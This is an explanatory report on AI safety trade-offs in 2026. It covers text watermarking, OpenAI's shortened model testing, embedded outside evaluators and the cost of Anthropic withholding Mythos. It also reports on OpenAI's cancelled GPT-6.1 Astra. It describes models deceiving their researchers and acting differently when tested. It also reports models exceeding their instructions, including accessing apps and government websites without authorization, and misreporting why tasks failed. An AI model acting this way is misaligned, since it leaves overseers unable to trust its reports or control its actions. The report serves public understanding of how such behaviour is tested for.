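On October 5, OpenAI announced that over the following weeks it would begin watermarking text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its coding tool, for eligible users in the EU. It would not do so by default anywhere else. Companies that use its models through the API can turn the watermark on in any country, but only for certain models. The announcement, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". On November 6, the company blog Timewell (2026) described the rollout as still under way.

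Only approved researchers and expert organizations can use OpenAI's text detector. OpenAI says it restricts access because the detector can miss watermarks and produce false positives. Rijo's figures support that caution, since the detection rate falls to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. For images and supported audio from its tools, OpenAI doesn't limit marking to the EU, and anyone can check such files with its public tool, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

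California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them. Neither duty covers text, so the law gives OpenAI, which is based in California, no legal reason to mark ChatGPT's writing.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. It had no durable way to limit the watermark by region, so it chose to mark text worldwide at launch, which went further than the EU required. Outside the EU, Anthropic therefore watermarks its text while ChatGPT's has no watermark by default, which is the situation described in OpenAI's survey.

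Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), a post on a widely read technology blog, objects to the altered word choices themselves, a complaint that OpenAI's survey hadn't covered. Google's test suggests that readers can't tell the difference, but customers who dislike the idea could still leave. Anthropic has said it is still evaluating ways to apply the watermark only where the law requires it.

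## Time allowed for testing OpenAI's models before release

Customers notice blocked questions and may resent watermarks, but they can't see how long a company tested a model before selling it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had learned to test faster.

### What testing consists of

Automated tests score a model on thousands of fixed questions or tasks. Human experts called red-teamers try to get harmful output from it. For example, a virologist might check how far the model will help with growing a dangerous strain. Outside evaluators also run tests. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI systems can do without human help, and Apollo Research tests whether models covertly work against their developers. When anyone finds a problem, the developer retrains the model or adds a safeguard, then tests again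 to see whether the fix worked or damaged anything else.

More computers speed up the automated tests. If a model misbehaves in one in 10,000 conversations, 30,000 test conversations give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a developer with enough chips can run them all in an afternoon.

Other steps have to happen one after another. For example, testers can't retest a fix until it has been made. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that act on their own for days or even weeks, and testing what such a model does in its second week means running it for two weeks. Assembling the necessary experts also takes time. In JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), the researcher Shayne Longpre explains that testing takes time and experts from dozens of disciplines.

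Measuring a model's full ability must also be done in sequence. METR gives the model a scaffold, software that lets it run programs and use tools. At first the model may fail for trivial reasons, such as misreading a tool's output, so staff study the failures, change the scaffold and run the tasks again. More staff can read more failures, but each round still depends on the one before.

### From six months to a few days

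OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, testers had only days to evaluate the reasoning model o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarizes a newspaper report.

| Model | Release | Reported time | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | OpenAI's testing as a whole |
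| o1-preview | September 2024 | About ten days | METR's access |
| o3 | April 2025 | Days, for some less than a week | Individual testers' access |

These figures exaggerate the drop, because a company could give several testers a week each, one after another. Still, the newspaper's eight sources, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, were describing their own experience. They said they now had "just days" for work that used to take "several months", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the change reckless.

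The sources blamed competition. The Decoder names Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep pace with, and TechBriefly adds makers of open-weight models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. The cut became public only because insiders talked about it. Kokotajlo, who had by then left OpenAI, told City AM that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could really do.

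METR's own reports fit this account. It found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did no better on its tests than the best public model it had evaluated, but could not confidently put an upper limit on what they could do. Small improvements to the scaffold had raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The published score was therefore a minimum, and an upper limit would be more useful for judging whether a model is safe.

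METR also had relatively little time to test o3. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it tested the model "in a relatively short time" with simple scaffolds and that it expected higher scores with more effort. METR did not say there how many days it had.

No one appears to have published a comparable figure for OpenAI's 2026 models.

### Whether automation explains the cut

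OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can certainly save time, but the saving has a ceiling. Suppose testing used to take time $T$, automation applies to a share $a$ of the work, and the automated work now runs $s$ times as fast. The new time is

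$$T_{\text{new}} = (1-a)\,T + \frac{a\,T}{s}$$

Automating half of a 26-week process still leaves 13 weeks of work, even if the automated half takes no time. Cutting the process to one week would require automating at least 96% of the original work. GPT-4's six months probably included repairs as well as tests. But even if only two of those months were testing, cutting that to one week would require automating nearly 90% of it, leaving a few days for the experts, outside evaluators and any retests.

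According to TechBriefly, testers discovered some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only two months into testing, which suggests that a shorter testing period could miss them. Once testers had found a capability, OpenAI could write an automated test for it and run it on every later model in hours. Automated tests save time, but they cover only dangers that someone has already found. A reasoning model like o3 may have others, and a team with a week has much less chance of finding them.

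Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes how OpenAI cut the time for alignment training from about nine months to three. This delay shrank for a good reason, because reusing data and code made the steps faster without removing any of them.

OpenAI had committed to testing its models for misuse by fine-tuning them on specialist data, such as material on viruses, but the Financial Times reported that it had done so only with older, less capable models. Thorough testing includes this step because it shows how much a determined attacker could get from a model, and it requires custom datasets and outside experts. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI answered that there is no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it follows best practices and documents them openly.

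Faster testing can't explain the missing result for o3-mini, since a faster test would still have produced one. OpenAI seems to have cut a corner, though it may have judged that the older result was informative enough.

A launch date set in advance can have the same effect, because testing then gets whatever time is left. Windows Central recalled a 2024 report that OpenAI had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

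### Testing an earlier version of the model

Developers often save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Testing a checkpoint while training continues saves time, but the company then sells a model that nobody has tested in exactly that form. A former technical employee of OpenAI called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models.

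OpenAI could check this with little effort by running its automated tests on both versions and comparing the scores. If automation has made testing as fast as the company said, this would add very little delay. The comparison would probably not detect a small change in an ability that the automated tests don't cover.

Testing an early version has advantages too. OpenAI says it has given outside testers early checkpoints and models with fewer safeguards, and some of them direct access to the chain of thought. Testing a version without safeguards shows what an attacker could obtain by getting past them. Testers who start early can also report problems while the developer can still fix them in training.

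Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested models too late, on the final checkpoint shortly before release. By then a company's staff may have been using the model for months. A misaligned model could do serious damage in that time, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to trouble, which a tester can't learn from the model alone. Apollo adds that models can sometimes recognize a test and may behave differently in it.

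Apollo gave the example of the Hugging Face incident, in which autonomous OpenAI systems attacked a company that hosts AI models. The incident happened much earlier in development than any test of the final checkpoint.

OpenAI built a model to work alone for very long periods. After running its existing tests, it found no reason to withhold the model from a limited group of employees. In use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that those tests, designed for shorter tasks, had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

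These failures appeared only when people gave the model real work, which weakens the case for replacing testing time with automation. It also weakens the case for simply returning to six months of testing, because the old tests might have missed the failures even with that much time.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

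1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The first layer covers the pre-release period that Apollo was worried about. But the accord, as Mascellino describes it, sets no minimum time for any test and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company could satisfy the third layer by giving an evaluator one week and showing them only what it chooses.

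The government's own testing plans are harder to judge. The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a start date. The text was still unreleased when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the White House's involvement has raised doubts about the federal testing center's independence. The center's officials, who belong to the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

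### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester with nearly the same access to a developer's models as an employee. In September 2026, Amodei called on every frontier company to admit a team of them and committed Anthropic to doing so. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a future law.

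Embedding evaluators during a model's training could ease the conflict between testing and speed. They already know the model when the company sets a launch date, so thorough testing adds less delay, but the company spends more on development. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

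Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported in October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Six METR employees use company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) emphasized in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

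Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

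The point about authority is hard to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The suspicion that METR will be too gentle is weaker, because in November it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, whose findings alarmed many people in the field.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed.

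The terms differ from one evaluator to another.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material | The same, and no results on internal-only models |

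*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce's staff can request more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, and they plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Apollo's team of six negotiated a similar right to explain publicly what limited its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

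Other researchers thought OpenAI had retreated from its pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

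Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction by that standard, because OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved while it was still internal. If Transluce finds a similar problem, it can tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

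## The four months Anthropic held back Mythos, and what a delay costs

OpenAI shortened its tests to release models sooner, whereas Anthropic kept its strongest model, Mythos, off the general market for about four months in 2026. Anthropic's revenue for that period has since become public, which allows a rough estimate of what the delay cost.

### From February to June

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February, according to Amodei's October post, which Constantin covered. Its staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24. On April 7 it announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a program that limited access to organizations defending important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that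 build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use, with a later price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic was worried about hacking. It said that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's own developers don't know about. It said the model had found nearly all of them without human steering and had written exploits, which are inputs or programs that take advantage of a flaw, for many. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

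An attacker with Mythos could write exploits faster than companies could repair their software, so Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. It also needed time to build classifiers that would block dangerous output, and it planned to try them first on a less capable Opus model.

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version with those safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

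Within days the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for all customers. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* quotes Anthropic as saying that officials had apparently learned of a jailbreak, which the company said had turned up only minor, already known flaws. The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), and global access returned on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

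Anthropic chose only the first of these two delays, and its length depends on where the count starts. The "four months" figure counts 17 weeks from mid-February to June 9. Counting from February 24 gives 15 weeks, and counting from the Glasswing announcement on April 7 gives nine. Developers always take some time between first trying a model internally and selling it, and Anthropic was still improving this one in March, so the nine weeks after the announcement are the part most clearly due to safety.

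### How much of the lead Anthropic lost

Amodei listed the decision to hold back Mythos among nine that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. Independent measurements roughly support this claim.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared the model with a straight line fitted to the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

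Subtracting one from the other gives Anthropic a lead over OpenAI of roughly four months. The intervals overlap, so the true gap could be far smaller or larger. If it was four months, nine weeks of delay used up about half of it, and 15 weeks nearly all. But Amodei was talking about the model in general, while Epoch AI measured only hacking skill, mostly in writing exploits.

Not everyone thought Anthropic still had a lead by then. In mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside testing suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's security version, was as powerful as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch AI said GPT-5.5 had looked equal to Mythos Preview because some testers had used an early, weaker checkpoint and because both models were already near the maximum score on several benchmarks.

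Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute favor Epoch AI's reading. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up over earlier frontier models, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In the institute's Cooling Tower simulation, the April version completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it.

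The next rival was GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model. In October, Anthropic said GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploits. That was six months after Glasswing began and about eight months after Anthropic first had a Mythos-class model. From June, most customers could buy the model's general abilities, but classifiers still blocked most of the hacking ability, so the defenders' head start lasted longer than the commercial delay.

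### Scarce chips and publicity

Safety may not have been the only reason Anthropic held back Mythos. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Richard Whaling of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, who shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but thought the company probably lacked the chips to serve such a large model to everyone. Any part of the four months that Anthropic would have spent waiting for chips anyway doesn't count toward the alignment tax.

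The timing fits Whaling's guess fairly well. *Anthropic*, an analyst note from the data company PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026), describes a deal for more than 220,000 of SpaceX's graphics processors at $1.25 billion a month, with the full price starting in July after a discounted ramp-up. General release therefore came just as Anthropic gained a great deal of new capacity. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Fable 5's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Either the newer model was cheaper to run or Anthropic no longer needed a high price to ration it.

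But a shortage of chips doesn't explain why Anthropic sold only to defenders. A company short of chips would normally raise the price and sell to whoever paid most, and Nolan noted that some customers might have paid a premium. Anthropic instead gave away up to $100 million of use. It probably chose who got the model for safety reasons, and the shortage probably made that decision easier.

Some people also suspect that Anthropic was seeking publicity. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an expert who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and thought Anthropic was planting seeds in a "hype garden". Stratechery sympathizes with people who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing, but found the cautious rollout easy to justify after trying Fable. It also says that Anthropic's safety policies tend to be good for its business.

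The tests by Epoch AI and the British institute rule out the strongest version of this suspicion, that the ability was invented, but they can't rule out that Anthropic enjoyed the attention. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that the program was "pretty great brand-building" and would appeal to chief security officers. If that won Anthropic contracts, the hold cost the company less than the sales it gave up.

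### A formula for the cost of waiting

Neither Amodei nor anyone else appears to have put a dollar figure on the hold. A simple formula for the cost $C$ is

$$C = R\,g\,W + L - A$$

$R$ is the company's weekly revenue, $g$ is the fraction by which the new model would increase it, and $W$ is the length of the delay in weeks. $L$ is the value of later sales lost because customers moved to a rival during the delay, and $A$ is the losses that waiting avoided.

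Weekly revenue is the only one of these that is well known. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, reports from the S-1, which covers the period to June 30, that revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. The second-quarter figure matches what Anthropic told prospective investors in August. Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported then that second-quarter revenue had risen at least 14-fold in a year, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*, gave the amount. The third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion comes from press reports.

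A quarter has 13 weeks, so $11.6 billion is about $0.89 billion a week. Suppose the new model would have added 10% to sales, and take the full 17 weeks. Leaving $L$ and $A$ at zero for now,

$$C = 0.89 \times 0.10 \times 17 \approx 1.5 \text{ billion dollars}$$

Other assumptions give quite different answers.

| Assumption | Weekly revenue | Share added | Weeks | Sales lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
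| Starting case | $0.89 billion | 10% | 17 | $1.5 billion |
| Delay counted from April 7 | $0.89 billion | 10% | 9 | $0.8 billion |
| Customers hardly care about the new model | $0.89 billion | 2% | 17 | $0.3 billion |
| The model raises sales by a quarter | $0.89 billion | 25% | 17 | $3.8 billion |
| Same delay at third-quarter revenue | $1.29 billion | 10% | 17 | $2.2 billion |

Each week of delay costs a company more as it grows, so the last row matters for later delays, such as OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's postponed training run.

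The starting case is probably too high for the Mythos hold. Seven of the 17 weeks fell in the first quarter, when Anthropic's revenue was only about $0.36 billion a week. Applying each quarter's weekly revenue to the weeks that fell in it lowers the estimate to about $1.1 billion. The lost profit would also be smaller than the lost revenue. According to Rolfes, Anthropic expected to spend 56 cents on compute for every dollar of second-quarter revenue. At that ratio, $1.5 billion of lost revenue would have meant about $0.7 billion of lost gross profit.

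The 10% is a guess, and revenue figures don't do much to pin it down. Revenue rose by $5.2 billion between the second and third quarters, when Fable 5 was on sale almost throughout. Ten percent of second-quarter revenue is $1.2 billion, so the guess amounts to a little under a quarter of the rise, which seems reasonable. But revenue had grown by 147% in the second quarter, when the public couldn't buy a Mythos-class model for most of the time, so growth alone would suggest that the hold had helped.

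### Sales that wait and sales that disappear

AI companies mostly sell use, so most of the sales missed during a delay are lost. A programmer who would have run Mythos all through April won't run it twice as much in August to catch up. A carmaker, by contrast, usually still sells the car when a family puts off buying it for four months. Some of the missing Mythos sales were only late. A company that put off rewriting an old program until a better model arrived may have bought nearly the same amount of computing in July. If half of the missing sales came back this way, the starting case would fall to about $0.75 billion.

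The term $L$ includes sales lost when customers leave. If customers who accounted for 1% of revenue had moved to OpenAI in the spring and stayed there for a year, Anthropic would have lost another $0.46 billion at its second-quarter revenue rate.

There is little sign that many customers left. Rolfes reports that Anthropic's annual run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $14 billion in February to $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May. The number of customers paying more than $1 million a year doubled to over 1,000 in two months. Anthropic could hold Mythos back partly because its public model was already ahead. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.5. A developer that was behind would probably have lost more customers by holding back the one model that could put it ahead.

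Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in cash on hand at Anthropic in October, so even the starting case would come to only about 1% of that.

### If every chip is already busy

The formula assumes that Anthropic could have served the new demand. Suppose instead that customers were already using every chip it had. It could then serve Mythos only by taking chips away from Opus, and its revenue would change only if a chip earned more running one than the other. If a share $s$ of the chips moves to the new model and each then earns $\rho$ times as much as before,

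$$g = s\,(\rho - 1)$$

Moving 30% of the chips to a model that earns 20% more per chip raises revenue by $g = 0.3 \times 0.2$, or 6%. At second-quarter revenue, a 17-week delay costs Anthropic $0.9 billion. If the new model is so large that each chip earns 20% less, $g$ is minus 6%, and the delay saves $0.9 billion.

So the price per token doesn't show whether holding the model back was expensive. Early estimates put Mythos Preview at roughly five times the price of Opus, but if it needed ten times the computing, each chip would have earned half as much as it did serving Opus. Anthropic hasn't published the model's size. Stratechery reports that demand for compute still exceeds supply, and Anthropic's revenue tripled during the hold, so its chips were probably close to fully used. That makes the likely cost of the delay lower than in the starting case.

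### How fast a lead decays

A new model earns extra only while it is better than what rivals sell. Rolfes wrote that benchmark leads have a "six- to 12-month half-life", while the cost of switching suppliers doesn't fade in the same way. He didn't say how he arrived at those numbers, but they are about the only published ones, and they fit into the formula easily. If the extra sales halve every $h$ months whether or not the model is on the market, a delay of $d$ months loses this share of everything the lead would ever have earned:

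$$1 - 2^{-d/h}$$

A four-month delay loses 37% of the lead's value if the half-life is six months and 21% if it is twelve. Either would count as a "significant chunk". At an initial $0.39 billion a month, the 10% figure from the starting case, the losses are $1.2 billion and $1.4 billion. The dollar amounts hardly depend on the half-life because a lead that fades faster is worth less in total.

GLM-5.3 suggests that leads in some skills fade at the fast end of this range or faster. Stratechery is even more pessimistic about the whole industry, describing leading models that Chinese open-weight developers copy through distillation soon after release. A developer's own next model also ends its predecessor's lead. Fable 5 was on the market for about three months before Fable 5.1 replaced it, less time than Anthropic had spent holding the class back.

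Rolfes's point about switching favors Anthropic. Large customers have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and ship software, and replacing it takes work even when a rival's model scores better. The difficulty of switching would also make it harder to win back customers who left because of a delay.

### The losses that waiting avoided

$A$ is the hardest term to estimate. Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, or about $160 billion over 17 weeks. If releasing Mythos without safeguards in February would have raised that cost by 1%, waiting saved about $1.6 billion, slightly more than the starting case.

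Whether it would have done so depends on what attackers lacked. If they lacked knowledge of flaws, Mythos may have added little, because earlier models were already good at finding them. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If attackers lacked working exploits, Mythos would have helped them much more, because Epoch AI found a clear jump in its ability to produce them.

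Despite its headline, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) cites a source who said that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. Skeptics also argued that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos on many tests and that the launch of GPT-5.5 hadn't caused a catastrophe. Their argument is weaker if, as Epoch AI concluded, the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits.

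Defenders used the head start. Across 21 notable organizations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of the increase came from money Anthropic and OpenAI were spending on the search for flaws, so it doesn't show how much Mythos itself added. Every flaw repaired before attackers found it still counts toward $A$.

Almost none of this appears in Anthropic's accounts. A hospital that avoids an attack pays Anthropic nothing for it, so a company that cared only about profit would leave out most of $A$ and find waiting much more expensive than society would. Anthropic can't legally do that because, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The law lets the company decide how much weight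 to give each.

Some of the losses that a delay avoids would fall on Anthropic. The June shutdown followed a jailbreak that exposed little, according to the company, but it left every customer without either model for two to three weeks. Under the 10% assumption, the shutdown cost around $0.2 billion. A serious attack by someone using an unguarded Mythos in March could have led to a much longer ban.

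### Holding back release but not internal use

Anthropic's staff had access to the model throughout the months the public waited for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a new 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic carried out before letting the model work as an agent more widely inside the company.

Delaying a model's internal use costs a company money by delaying later models, because its researchers use each model to build the next. Suppose the new model lets them do 25% more work a week. If they get it 17 weeks late, they lose 4.25 weeks of work at the old pace. Making that up takes 3.4 weeks at the new pace, so every later model arrives about 3.4 weeks late. If revenue grows by 45% a quarter and depends entirely on how good the models are, that lag makes each later quarter's revenue about 9%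 lower. On quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, the loss is $1.6 billion every quarter, compared with a single loss of $1.5 billion for the release delay.

Revenue doesn't depend only on the models, so the true figure is smaller. But the comparison shows why a company would delay a launch much more readily than it would keep a model from its own engineers. Rolfes reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic puts into production. According to Mowshowitz, the S-1 makes AI that speeds up its own development the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

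The hold therefore cost Anthropic sales but barely affected its research. It also did not reduce the risks that arise inside the company. IST notes that Anthropic saw the model's most worrying behavior only after the 24-hour review, when employees were already using the model under monitoring.

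## OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic held back Mythos because of what attackers might do with it, whereas OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026 because of the model's own behavior. Two months later, Anthropic announced delays at four stages of its work, including one for a model it hadn't started training.

### What went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra

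Astra is OpenAI's name for its most capable models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and planned to release version 6.1 in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the new version was expected to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help.

OpenAI's tests also found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) attributes this account to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Gangwar adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers.

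The improvement and the overstepping probably both come from the model's persistence. Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to update a sales report, but the agent can't access one of the files. A model that gives up easily will stop and say so. A more persistent one may find the figures through an email app that the employee left open, and a test that checks only the finished report will score it higher. If the agent then gives a false account of where it got the figures, the employee can't correct it. Training the model to stop at every obstacle would prevent the overstepping but also remove some of the improvement, the same kind of performance loss that safety training caused in the refusal experiments.

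### Cancelled version, late product

News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the release or delayed it. Gangwar described a cancellation, as did *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), which relayed the New York Times. The Associated Press story in Japan Today, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, has OpenAI "delaying" the release, and Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, also expected a delay. Jain said the version "didn't quite meet the bar", which fits either account.

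On November 17 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls its "new frontier model". Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, compares the price of the new Sol, OpenAI's cheaper line, with the prices of Sol 6 and Sol 6.1, but compares the new Astra's price only with that of Astra 6. OpenAI therefore sold a version 6.1 of Sol but never one of Astra. It cancelled Astra 6.1, and customers waited longer for the next Astra.

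The replacement arrived 50 days after the decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch in October, so the delay was between about two and a half and seven weeks, depending on the planned day. That isn't long by the industry's standards. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic took about three months to get from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "blocker deception", which presumably means misleading the user about why the model didn't finish a task. This is similar to the honesty problem in version 6.1, so OpenAI checked the replacement for it. The company may not have removed every fault, but by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra it showed that it considered any that remained tolerable.

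### OpenAI's pauses in training

A week before the cancellation, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". According to Japan Today, the pause came after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization.

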